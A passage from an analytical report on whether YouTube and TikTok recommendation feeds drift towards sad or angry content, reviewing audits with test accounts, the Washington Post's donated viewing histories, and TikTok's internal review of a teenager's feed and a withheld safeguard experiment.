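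That difference limits what the audit of emotional tastes can show, because it covered only the Up Next list. A homepage has no current video to dominate the recommendations, so viewing history probably matters more there. Habib (2025) reports in his dissertation, *How do social media platforms influence user behaviors?*, that a single click on a YouTube video increased that topic's presence in the home feed by 43%. Nobody has run the same test for tone, and carry-over on the homepage could be larger than the 14% found in the Up Next list beside the fixed videos.

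Offline tests on film and fan-fiction data provide a parallel. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) found that personalised recommenders amplified items with content warnings less than recommenders that chose by popularity or at random. One personalised recommender suggested fewer such items than the users' histories contained. A history includes many interests, and a recommender that uses all of them can give less weight to any single one.

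YouTube doesn't seem to favour negative videos in general. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, found that a video's view count predicts how often YouTube recommends it, but its sentiment does not. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) reports that anger fell as its accounts followed recommendations. Both results are compatible with the audit, because angry videos can lead to one another without being more common in recommendations overall.

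### Problems with the audit

The accounts behaved far more single-mindedly than people do. Each one picked the highest-scoring of 20 videos 100 times in a row. If scores follow a bell curve, those picks would average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while a person who picked the angrier of two random videos would average only about 0.6 above it. The audit therefore shows how YouTube responds to an extreme, steady taste. A milder taste would probably get a weaker response, but the audit can't show how much weaker.

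Errors in measuring tone also matter more when the account always picks the top-scoring video, because videos with inflated scores are more likely to be picked. The anger and grievance scores are the percentage of words in a transcript that belong to each category. A 20-word transcript with one angry word therefore scores 5%, while a 2,000-word rant with 60 angry words scores 3%, so the account would pick the short clip. If YouTube then recommended more short clips, the anger scores could stay high even though few of the videos were angry.

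Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, note that word lists are often not very accurate compared with newer methods. According to *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, the program that scored negativity and positivity works particularly well on short, informal text. Full video transcripts are often neither short nor informal. The resulting errors are unlikely to cancel out between the groups, because only the test accounts selected videos by those scores.

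YouTube may also have responded to something that merely accompanies anger, such as a creator or a niche subject. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge this and used many starting videos to reduce the risk. Yet *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) reports that channels popular with ideologically extreme users tend to produce more angry and aggrieved content. An account that looks for angry words could easily end up watching those channels, and YouTube could then recommend more from them without detecting any emotion.

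The table for the fixed videos contains 18 results. If no taste had any effect, about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Nine did, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Any single result is less certain, and anger carried over significantly in only one of three categories. Recommendations to the same account also tend to resemble one another, so pooling them can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

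The preprint is unfinished, with placeholder letters where the number of repetitions and the share of videos with transcripts should be. One passage mentions eight starting videos per category and another ten, but only ten gives the total of 560 accounts. The interval between requests for the fixed videos is 10 steps in one place and 20 in another. The text puts the increase in grievance from fitness videos at 148%, but the table lists 163% for fitness and 148% for gaming. These problems don't make the main finding wrong, and the increases for anger are probably too large to be a mistake. The differences beside the fixed videos, which are the ones that matter for spillover, are much smaller and so more vulnerable to such mistakes.

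### Does YouTube only give people what they want?

One could argue that the audit found nothing wrong, since the accounts kept choosing angry videos and YouTube offered them more. People who enjoy angry political commentary may be as entitled to it as others are to basketball videos.

The best evidence for this view comes from political videos. In their main experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had four accounts watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos that person had chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. They repeated this for 125 people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right content. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan viewers.

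In the audit of emotional tastes, too, each list as a whole must have been milder than the video picked from it, because the account always picked the highest-scoring one. The audit shows that recommendations move towards a person's choices, but not that they are more extreme than those choices.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulates 600 users and 600 items in five political categories, with a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. When users started with one far-right item and then chose recommendations at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users chose according to their own tastes, they consumed fewer extreme items than they would have without a recommender, because few of them wanted such items. An audit that ignores how people choose can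 therefore find a real tendency in the software and still greatly overestimate how many people it affects. Habib and Nithyanand's accounts did choose by taste, which partly answers this objection, but nobody knows how many viewers have tastes that resemble the anger rule.

Habib and Nithyanand accept that "giving users what they want" accurately describes their result, but they think it leaves out two problems. First, autoplay and endless scrolling encourage quick, low-effort decisions, so watch time may reflect habit or impulse more than considered or lasting tastes. Second, people choose from what the platform offers, so its recommendations help create the preferences it then records. Habib and Nithyanand say that 76% of the videos people watch on YouTube come from recommendations.

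*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) supports the first point with a mathematical model. In the model, people's choices in the moment can conflict with what they want overall, and the platform sees only the choices. Changes to the content that raise engagement can make people either happier or less happy, and a platform that measures only engagement can't tell which. Engagement may even climb steadily until users abruptly quit.

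The audit can't show which description fits YouTube's viewers. Its accounts had no wishes that could conflict with their choices, and they only added videos to a watch history, so the experiment didn't measure whether emotional videos hold people's attention. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter comes closer to showing which description fits users of that platform, because they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those in the ranked feed.

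The defence that YouTube gives users what they want is much weaker for angrier videos on unrelated subjects. Somebody who keeps choosing angry news has given YouTube some reason to suggest more of it, but no such reason to suggest angrier gaming videos. However, the audit's evidence is also weaker for gaming, where the increase in anger was under 6% and not statistically significant.

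## What happens when a test account lingers on sad videos?

The accounts in the YouTube audit picked videos by counting words and didn't imitate any particular kind of person. On TikTok, journalists and campaigners have set up accounts that behave like unhappy teenagers. When these accounts linger on sad videos about mental health, they get many more of them, sometimes within half an hour. But lingering on these videos signals an interest in both a subject and a mood, so the feed can fill with sadness without any spillover.

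### From break-ups to depression in 36 minutes

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal studied TikTok with more than a hundred automated accounts, according to the Online News Association's *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The Journal gave each account an age, a location and some interests, but never entered the interests into the app. The accounts showed their interests only by stopping to watch, and sometimes rewatch, videos with matching hashtags or images.

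The technology site 9to5Mac describes a test account, kentucky_96, whose interests were sadness and depression. Its 15th video, less than three minutes in, was a sad clip about losing people, which it watched twice. It then lingered on videos about heartbreak and emotional pain, and after about 80 videos TikTok began to offer it more about love and break-ups. The account swiped past several of these, including some about missing an ex, but stopped for videos about depression and anxiety. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, depression had overtaken relationships in its feed, and from then on 93% of its videos were about sadness or depression.

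TikTok seems to have personalised the feed by subject at first, showing videos about relationships until the account stopped lingering on them. Videos about missing an ex are usually sad, so lingering on them indicated a subject as well as a mood. This fits the AutoLike runs, which suggested that TikTok personalises by topic first. The 93% figure combines sadness with depression, so it can't show whether sad videos on other subjects became more common.

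TikTok objected that the accounts did not represent real users. But around Christmas that year it announced tests of ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos, for instance about extreme dieting, sadness or break-ups, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026). To do this for sadness, TikTok would need a way to identify sad videos. Such a rule might have limited the sad videos recommended to the AutoLike account that liked them on every subject, although it evidently didn't do so for the account that liked sad cats.

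### Amnesty's 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) compared groups of accounts with different interests. Amnesty and two partners that audit online platforms set up 40 automated TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds, half in the United States and half in Kenya. Each was meant to run for just under an hour a day for ten days. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the end, leaving 31 for analysis.

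The accounts never liked, searched or followed anything. They watched a video twice if its description contained a term from a list, and skipped it otherwise. One list had 150 terms related to mental health, and another had 480 general terms on subjects such as comedy, travel and animals. The table shows how many of the videos served to the American accounts had a term from the mental health list.

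| What the account rewatched | Videos with a mental health term |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 40–55% at the peak, between days five and eight |
| Mental health, then only 64 of the darker terms | 40–55% at the peak, then a fall after day five |
| Mental health and general interests | Under 1% |
| General interests only | 2–4% on three of the five accounts |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, even with about five accounts in each group. The speed varied a lot, though, with some accounts reaching their first peak after 500 to 600 videos and others after 1,500 to 2,000.

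The list mixes topic with tone, since it includes both "mentalhealthmatters" and "sadtiktok". Three reviewers each coded 540 videos from accounts in the two groups that rewatched only mental health videos. The share they classed as potentially harmful rose from 17% on the first day to 44% on the tenth. Almost half of these were posts in which people described their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Amnesty International argues that such posts may harm a vulnerable teenager when they fill a feed, which is plausible. But some of them may not be very sad, so the 44% doesn't measure tone.

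The report's headline figure, that almost half the videos were potentially harmful after five or six hours, may also be a little high. In the coded sample, 62% of the videos with a listed term were potentially harmful, compared with 18% of those without one. At those rates, if 40–55% of a feed's videos had a listed term, about 36–42% of the feed would be potentially harmful.

The accounts that switched to the darker terms produced an unexpected result. On four of the five American accounts, fewer than 1% of the videos had any of these terms, before or after the switch. The accounts therefore found almost nothing to rewatch, and their feeds drifted away from mental health. So the feed needed a continuing signal, and it didn't keep getting darker by itself. (Hashtags are an imperfect guide here, because some of the most extreme videos had none.)

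A researcher also ran one account by hand for an hour in each of three countries, rewatching anything sad or related to mental health. These feeds changed much faster. In the United States, 57% of the videos from the 20th video on were about mental health problems. In the Philippines the figure was 58% from the 12th minute, and in Kenya it was 72% from the 20th minute. Salvatore Romano, whose group AI Forensics worked on the study, told the Mozilla Foundation that the Philippine account changed fastest. By the report's figures, the American one did. The order probably means little, because there was only one account per country.

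The accounts run by hand may have changed faster partly because the software missed many potentially harmful videos. More than half of those in the coded sample had no listed term, so an automated account would have skipped them, which signals a lack of interest to TikTok. A person can also hear sad music or see somebody crying, while the software read only the description, but the faster change does not by itself show that TikTok responds strongly to mood.

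### Copying one viewer's history in France

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in July and August 2025 with three accounts registered as French 13-year-olds. As before, a researcher rewatched videos that were sad or about mental health and skipped everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three had received them in under three hours.

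So nearly the whole feed came to be about mental health, but at most half of it was depressive. This would happen if TikTok chose videos mainly by subject and about half of its mental health videos were depressive. Knowing the real proportion would help show whether TikTok had also responded to the sadness.

The automated part of the study is better controlled. The researchers exported the watch history of one of the accounts run by hand and copied its first 150, 200, 250, 300 or 393 videos onto new accounts, two for each length. Each new account watched the same videos for the same number of seconds. After a 30-minute wait, the researchers collected 201 recommendations per account without watching or skipping any, so that measuring the feed didn't change it. They did the same with two baseline accounts that had watched only harmless videos, for a total of 12 accounts.

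When rewatched sad videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad, and when they made up 7.6%, 16% were. The reviewers counted a recommendation as sad only if they agreed on it, so these results are conservative in that respect. Sampling error on 402 recommendations is roughly three or four percentage points either way. The jump from 4.9% to 13% is well outside that range, but the difference between 13% and 16% could be chance.

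Amnesty International describes this as more than doubling the share of sad content, which is accurate but easy to misread. The 4.9% is a share of everything in the history, including the videos the account skipped. In a history of 200 videos, it would mean the account watched about ten sad videos twice and skipped most of the rest. A teenager who enjoyed the other 190 would give TikTok very different signals about their interests. The comparison is also between the new feed and the old history, and some sad videos would have appeared whatever the account had watched.

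Sad videos had fewer views and comments than harmless ones, so TikTok probably wasn't recommending them just because they were popular. Lingering on self-harm videos changed the feeds less than lingering on sad ones did, perhaps because TikTok removes or restricts more self-harm videos.

The highest combined share of depressive and self-harm videos in the automated tests was 21.4%, far below what the researcher had seen when running accounts by hand. Some of the original videos had disappeared by the time of the copying, which weakened the signal, and real phone use may send TikTok more information. The automated figures are still safer to quote.

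TikTok did not comment before publication. It later said that the method produced a predetermined outcome and that the company removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone watches them, according to *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. The removal figure has little to do with tone, because most sad videos break no rules. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive design could harm users, according to Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026).

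### An hour of scrolling in Mexico

The tests in France and Kenya relied on watch time. *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026), by the British research agency Revealing Reality, also used likes, follows and searches. The agency worked with the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation and Mexico's National Institute of Public Health. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers interviewed 12 children and based test accounts on some of them.

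One account imitated Helena, a 16-year-old who said that TikTok showed her "nothing but sad things" although she opened it to distract herself. It followed a random sample of the accounts she followed. The researchers used it for five minutes a day over 12 days. For the first four days they only scrolled. For the next four they liked up to five videos a day about mental health or depression and followed up to three of the accounts that posted them. In the last four they searched for related terms.

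The feed began with memes, singing clips and posts about relationships. The first emotional videos were nostalgic or regretful and about former partners. Later ones were about loneliness, low self-worth and distress. The first video that explicitly mentioned suicide appeared on day eight, after less than 40 minutes of total use. By day ten, almost every video was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness.

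Like kentucky_96's, this account's feed moved from break-ups to depression. Both subjects are sad, so the break-up videos may have led TikTok to recommend videos about depression. But the researchers were choosing videos about mental health, and TikTok could have produced the same path by following that subject.

The account was also more likely to be shown sad videos from the start, because Helena's own feed was already full of them and at least one of those in the test came from an account it had followed earlier. By day ten the researchers had begun searching, so we can't tell how much of the change came from likes and follows alone. 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok, Instagram and X exposed Latin America’s children to violent and sexualised content* refers to "ordinary use", but Revealing Reality is more careful and says that its accounts illustrate what TikTok can show a child, not how often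 or to how many children.

Several of the TikTok accounts in Mexico also received offers of coins for watching, such as ten coins for every 30 seconds. If people accept such offers, watch time becomes a worse guide to what they like.

### Sad videos that nobody asked for

TikTok showed videos about sadness or disillusionment to all three hand-run French accounts within five minutes, before the researcher had indicated any preference. This can't be spillover or any other kind of drift, because TikTok had no behaviour to respond to yet. So a new feed isn't neutral in tone, and a new user soon gets the chance to linger on something sad. This early exposure also makes other reports of sad videos "within minutes" less striking.

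One such report, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, December 2026), describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and self-harm videos appeared within five minutes. The accounts had shown no interest in self-harm, so this could be spillover. To establish that, we would need to know how soon self-harm videos reach a boy's account that has shown no interest in appearance. The two subjects may also overlap, since some videos about appearance encourage viewers to dislike their bodies.

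In the 2023 study, five American accounts rewatched only general videos. On three of them, 2–4% of the videos in the feed had a mental health term, and the share briefly reached 12%, or six videos out of 50. Amnesty International suggests that some descriptions may have contained terms from both lists, or that the videos were popular. Accounts that rewatched both general and mental health videos got fewer mental health videos, the opposite of what we would expect if general interests spilled over. The difference of a few percentage points is most likely normal variation between accounts.

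All of these figures count only videos about mental health or self-harm, so they can't show whether the cooking or football videos in the same feeds also became sadder.

### Do these accounts behave like people?

TikTok gave a fuller version of its objection after the Journal tested eight more accounts, this time with videos about the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023. Seven of the eight were at some point shown a stretch of about 50 videos in which more than half were about the war. A TikTok spokeswoman replied in the Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, that real people like, share and search for videos, follow others and enjoy a wide range of content.

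The part about likes and searches isn't very convincing, because Helena's test account liked, followed and searched, and its feed still became sad. Amnesty International argues that these extra signals would probably have strengthened the effect in its own tests.

The objection about a wide range of content is much stronger, and the 2023 study supports it. Accounts that rewatched both general and mental health videos had almost no mental health videos in their feeds. The general list had about three times as many terms, and TikTok probably has far more videos that match them, so most of what these accounts rewatched was presumably about pets, travel and similar topics. Many teenagers who watch an occasional sad video may behave more like these accounts than like one that rejects everything cheerful. 9to5Mac reports that feeds narrowed quickly even for the Journal's accounts with diverse interests,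 but a feed can narrow without becoming sad.

TikTok's complaint that the outcome is predetermined is partly right. If an account rewatches only sad videos, any working recommender will offer it more. But that doesn't determine how many more, and TikTok says it sets limits. Its 2024 risk assessment, which Amnesty International quotes, describes measures to prevent concentrated content on subjects such as sadness, grief, loneliness and hopelessness. An account that keeps rewatching such videos is a fair way to test those measures, even if few people use TikTok like that, but it is a poor way to estimate what happens to the average user.

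TikTok has also criticised small samples. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025) reports that when the campaign group Global Witness accused TikTok of favouring far-right content, the company dismissed the evidence as the "anecdotal experience of just three accounts". The same criticism applies to the three French accounts run by hand, and even more to the single account based on Helena. There were more automated French accounts, but those with sad videos in their histories all copied the same researcher's viewing, so they show how TikTok responded to one person's behaviour, repeated with different lengths of history.

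Test accounts can also understate the effect on vulnerable people, the opposite of the error TikTok has in mind, because they follow a fixed rule while a person's mood changes. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that about 80% of his feed related to mental health when he felt low. He said TikTok kept showing him sad videos when he felt happy again, and that this "messes me up".

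## What do the feeds of real people show?

Researchers can choose what a test account watches, but the account has no moods to affect its viewing. Real people's moods and tastes change, which makes their feeds more realistic but much harder to interpret. The most detailed public description of one person's feed comes from TikTok's own staff, who reviewed it after a teenager's death.

### TikTok's review of one feed

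Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, died by suicide in February 2022. In March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek contacted TikTok for an article about him, the company's safety and algorithm teams reconstructed what he had watched and wrote a confidential 14-page review. Businessweek reported the review's contents in a feature in August 2026. No One Planned This' *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces the feature in full.

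The reviewers analysed 7,563 videos that TikTok had served to Nasca in the two weeks before he died, or about 540 a day. They found that 73% broke no rules but shared a group of themes, including mental health struggles, suicide awareness, survivors' stories, loneliness and break-ups. Almost another 10% broke TikTok's rules on suicide and self-harm, bringing the total to more than 6,000 videos.

The 73% figure measures subjects more than tone, since a survivor's story can be hopeful. It also covers only two weeks, so it shows how bleak the feed was but not how it became bleak. A school friend told Businessweek that Nasca used to send him funny videos, then began sending posts about suicide around late January 2022. This suggests that the feed drifted, although the videos people share are only a small sample of what they see.

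Many of Nasca's searches were about sports and comedy, but he also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by musicians who had struggled with depression. The reviewers thought these song searches had probably led the algorithm to keep recommending similar content. If so, a taste for sad music may have brought in videos about despair, which would be a case of spillover. But collaborative filtering could also have linked the songs to videos about depression through their shared fans. Nasca also searched for posts about suicide the day before he died, but that was too late to explain most of the two weeks.

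The rule-breaking videos came to roughly 50 a day. TikTok's claim that it removes nine in ten such videos before anyone watches them can still be true. Personalisation can concentrate the rest on the few accounts most likely to watch them, so a low average across the platform is a poor guide to the worst feeds.

Bloomberg's *TikTok’s Algorithm Keeps Pushing Suicide to Vulnerable Kids* (2023) reported that more than a year after Nasca's death, his account was still receiving videos about hopelessness, unrequited love and suicide. When an account is inactive, a recommender has no new data for revising its estimate of the user's interests. Anyone who opened the account to look may also have reinforced these recommendations by lingering on the videos.

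### The safeguard that 15 million people didn't get

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to break up what it calls filter bubbles, meaning feeds that repeat one kind of potentially harmful content. By early 2022 it had applied the change to 90% of its American users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, as a control group. On 25 January 2022 it randomly assigned Nasca's account to the control group, so the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design", in the reviewers' words.

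TikTok calls this kind of experiment a backtest. The company gives a change to nearly everyone, withholds it from a random group, and compares the two to measure its effect. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* finds the proportions odd, because Google tries new features on a small group first, and infers that TikTok already expected the change to be an improvement. That seems likely, and it makes the decision to withhold the change harder to defend, because TikTok would have believed that the change made the feed safer.

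The reviewers wrote that the decision balanced safety against being able to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended, and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. These explanations are compatible, since one experiment can measure both safety and use, but neither explains why the control group had to be so large or include children. A former team leader in TikTok's trust and safety department told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry, but this one had far too many people in its control group and should have excluded minors and dangerous content.

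The reviewers recommended cutting the control group to less than 1% of users and limiting each user's time in it to seven days, down from six or twelve months. According to an update to the document, even a group a tenth of the size would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard.

On 19 August 2026, US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) sent TikTok's chief executives 13 questions and asked for answers by 1 September. They wanted the full review, the number of minors in each group, and the test results, including any differences between the groups. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that TikTok did not respond to a request for comment on the letter. In its statement for the original feature, the company said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it continued to invest in detecting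 and removing content that breaks its rules.

Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 September, says that Businessweek then published the review, which TikTok had not wanted the senators to see. The review concerns one account, though. Nobody appears to have published the results of the comparison between the two groups. (A separate New York lawsuit, covered in The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026), alleges that TikTok gave some young users safety tools that didn't work.)

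### Why one feed can't show what caused a death

The review can't establish that the feed caused Nasca's death, or that the safeguard would have saved him, because we don't know what would have happened to him with a different feed. The available facts fit several explanations. The videos may have made him despair. He may already have been in despair and lingered on videos that matched it. Something else in his life may have lowered his mood and changed what he watched. These explanations can all be true at once, as in the outer loop described earlier, where mood and feed make each other worse.

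Businessweek reports that Nasca had no history of mental health problems. This is weak evidence against the idea that he was unwell long before his feed changed, because teenagers often hide distress from their families. TikTok also examined his account because he had died. We can't judge how dangerous a feed like his is without knowing how many other teenagers had equally bleak feeds and came to no harm.

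The random selection doesn't solve this problem, because randomisation makes two large groups comparable but can't show what would have happened to any one member. It is also unclear whether the control group ever had the safeguard. According to Carville's article on the letter, TikTok "switched off" the safeguard for that group, but according to the earlier feature, the group kept the old version of the app. If Nasca had the safeguard until 25 January and then lost it, that could explain why his friend noticed a change around then. If he never had it, his feed's rules didn't change that day, and the change his friend noticed must have had another cause.

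The safeguard may have been too weak to help in any case. Most American users already had it when Amnesty ran its 2023 tests, yet mental health videos still peaked at about half of the feed for the American accounts that rewatched only those videos. It is very unlikely that all of those accounts were in a control group.

TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe its platform had caused any user's suicide. Nasca's parents sued the company for wrongful death, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 after TikTok invoked Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending. Because TikTok's defence was legal immunity, the dismissal is little evidence of whether the feed contributed to Nasca's death.

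None of this excuses the test, because a company can be wrong to withhold a safeguard from children even if nobody can prove it would have saved a particular child.

### What the missing results could reveal

The comparison between the groups would be much better evidence about tone drift than the review of one account. It covers millions of real people, assigned at random, over months, and no outside researcher has comparable data.

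A useful analysis would compare how many people in each group had feeds that were mostly sad, and how long those feeds stayed that way. Comparing the average tone of the two groups' feeds could hide the safeguard's effect. As an invented example, suppose that 99% of users have feeds in which 20% of the videos are sad, and the other 1% are in a filter bubble where 80% are. If the safeguard halves the 80% to 40% and leaves everyone else's feed alone, the average falls only from 20.6% to 20.2%. TikTok could then truthfully report that the safeguard barely changed the feed, even though it would have halved the share of sad videos for 150,000 people in a control group of 15 million.

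It could also focus on people who had shown an interest in sad material before the test began, for example by searching for sad songs. The safeguard may change what people watch, so choosing them by their behaviour after the test began would make the groups incomparable again.

Spillover would be harder to establish. If sports and cooking videos were sadder in the control group's feeds, a taste for sad videos might have spread to those subjects. But the safeguard might also produce this difference directly, by detecting sad videos on any subject and spacing them out in the other group's feeds. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to know how the safeguard selects the videos it limits.

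The test might also provide evidence about the outer loop, the least certain part of the theory. If people without the safeguard later searched for more sad content than people with it, the feed must have changed what they looked for, because the groups started out alike. That would be much stronger evidence than the browsing experiment on mood and choice, which lasted minutes.

It also matters whether the safeguard changed how much people used TikTok. If they used it less, the company had a commercial reason to keep feeds repetitive. If they used it as much or more, as in Facebook's test of showing less borderline nudity, the company would have lost nothing by making feeds safer. The seven-day limit that the reviewers proposed would protect people better but make some of these questions unanswerable. At 540 videos a day, a week is long enough for a feed to change, but probably too short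 for a person's habits or mood to change in response.

### Some subjects are harder to skip away

The Washington Post studied many people in less detail, using TikTok viewing histories that readers downloaded and donated. iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports that the full collection covered six months of viewing by more than 1,100 volunteers. In December 2025 the Post published an analysis of nearly 900 American users, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*. The analysis found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many other subjects, meaning that watching one brought more of them and skipping did less to remove them.

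The journalists downloaded the 14.8 million videos that volunteers had been shown and sorted them by keywords in the transcripts and on-screen text. To measure stickiness, they took each video on a subject and calculated

$$\text{change} = N_{\text{next 50}} - N_{\text{previous 50}}$$

where $N$ is the number of videos on that subject among the 50 served after or before it. They then averaged the changes separately for videos that people had watched at least 90% of and videos they had skipped. For cats or politics, it took 1.3 skips on average to undo the effect of one full view. For mental health it took 2.2.

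This difference can matter more than it seems to. Suppose the effects simply add up, and a person either finishes or skips every video on a subject. If it takes $k$ skips to cancel one full view, the subject grows in the feed whenever the share that the person finishes is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

which is about 43% for cats and 31% for mental health. Someone who finishes 40% of both kinds would gradually get fewer cats and more mental health, although they treat the two alike and skip most of each.

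TikTok videos about ADHD led Amy Russell, one of the volunteers, to seek a diagnosis, which she says changed her life for the better. Afterwards she couldn't get rid of the videos by scrolling past them, and roughly one in 11 videos in her feed was about mental health. She told the Post that the cat videos she would have preferred "disappear really quickly".

The Post's figures don't prove that TikTok gives mental health special treatment. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggests that the subject may persist in feeds because people only want it sometimes. Someone might skip a video about anxiety at lunch and watch three that evening. If those all fall within the next 50 videos, the lunchtime skip will seem to have had little effect, though the person's later viewing kept the subject in the feed. Similarly, people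 who finish one video about anxiety probably finish the next few, so the measured effect of one view may be the effect of several.

Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota suggests other explanations. People who see many mental health videos might stay longer or spend more money on the platform, or the effect might be an unintended result of a system optimising for what it predicts people want. TikTok's spokesperson called the Post's method incomplete and said it doesn't reflect how the recommender works, but the article doesn't mention a specific error.

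The analysis also doesn't show that sad videos are sticky, because it groups videos by subject, not mood. A joke about losing your keys counts as mental health if it mentions ADHD, but a video about a dying dog doesn't. According to InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?*, the Post also found skincare stickier than politics or Taylor Swift. Skincare isn't an especially sad subject, so a subject can persist for reasons other than its mood.

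Still, a feed can become more distressing without moving far from its subject, as it did for two TikTok users. Ace Bannon, a 19-year-old in Utah, began watching videos about autism because many of his friends were autistic. He told the Post that TikTok then showed him one video after another of autistic adults describing childhood trauma. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, stopped using the app for a while because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. These two cases don't show how common such changes are.

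### When a relationship ends

Most people will never have a feed like Nasca's, but many will scroll on their phones during a break-up. The Star's *The breakup loop* (2026), by Jonathan Wolfe, reports that mental health experts see TikTok's stream of break-up videos as an example of social media companies failing to protect users. According to the headline, the algorithm "may keep you heartbroken".

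The Post's analysis helps explain how that could happen. Suppose someone finishes 60% of the break-up videos they see in the first weeks, but only 35% two months later, when they feel better. If break-up videos are as hard to get rid of by skipping as mental health videos, their number keeps growing as long as the person finishes more than 31% of them, so the feed would keep getting sadder even though the person feels better. If they are as easy to get rid of as cat videos, the threshold is 43% and their number falls. The Post didn't publish a figure for break-ups, so either is possible.

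The Post also found that watching videos about romantic relationships made people more likely to encounter mental health content. The feeds of the Wall Street Journal's kentucky_96 and the account that imitated Helena in Mexico similarly moved from heartbreak to depression. Because the Post found the link among hundreds of real users, it is less likely to be a quirk of how those two accounts behaved. Part of the link may come from the keywords, because relationship videos often use words such as "trauma" and "anxious", which could put the same video under both headings.

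All of this can happen through subjects alone, since most break-up videos are sad. It may matter little to the person scrolling whether the feed is sad because of its subjects or because TikTok has learned to favour sad videos, but the cause affects what would help. Removing the break-up videos will restore the old mood if the subject is the cause, but if TikTok has learned to favour sad videos, the remaining cooking and football videos will still be gloomier than before.

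A break-up is useful for studying drift in tone because it has a date. Researchers could compare the tone of the cooking videos in a person's feed before the break-up, just after it, and once the person has stopped watching break-up videos. They would also need to check how long the person watched sad cooking videos, because heartbreak may change what people linger on, whatever the subject.

### What a donated history can separate

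A donated history lists the videos that TikTok served, including those the person swiped past. It is much better than asking people what they remember, since they probably forget most of what they skip. It can also help show whether a feed is responding to its user's preferences. Suppose 40% of the videos in each of two people's feeds are sad. One person finishes 60% of the sad videos and 30% of the rest, so the feed could be responding to a preference. The other finishes 30% of both, which points to some other cause, such as what is popular that week.

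iPhone in Canada reports that, on average, only 10% of the videos the volunteers watched came from creators they followed, and TikTok's algorithm suggested the other 90%. But those suggestions depend on users' earlier behaviour, so the volunteers could still influence them.

The histories are less informative about what people wanted. TikTok's export leaves out how long somebody watched each video, so the Post presumably worked it out from the video's length and the time until the next video. Someone who put the phone down to answer the door would then appear to have watched to the end. The export also omits uses of the "Not interested" button, so a person who pressed it on 50 sad videos looks the same as one who only swiped past them.

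A watch history doesn't record the viewer's mood or the candidate videos TikTok didn't show. We can't use it to work out how the same person's feed would have differed if they had skipped one more video in January. The participants were also volunteers, and people who worry about their feeds may be keener than others to have a newspaper examine them.

Researchers can make part of the missing comparison by replaying a real person's history on new accounts and then varying what those accounts do, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did on YouTube. On TikTok, one account could keep finishing sad videos while another skipped them. But researchers would need to know how long the person watched each video, and for most people only TikTok has that record.

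## Do some feeds drift towards cheerful content instead?

Some feeds do become more cheerful. When a program opens a political video on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical clips, and swipes on without showing any preference, the feed becomes more cheerful almost at once. On TikTok, accounts that started with videos about climate change or vaccines ended up with cooking videos. In the tests where feeds grew sadder or angrier, researchers gave the recommenders very different signals and used different baselines, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

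### From warships to pets and memes

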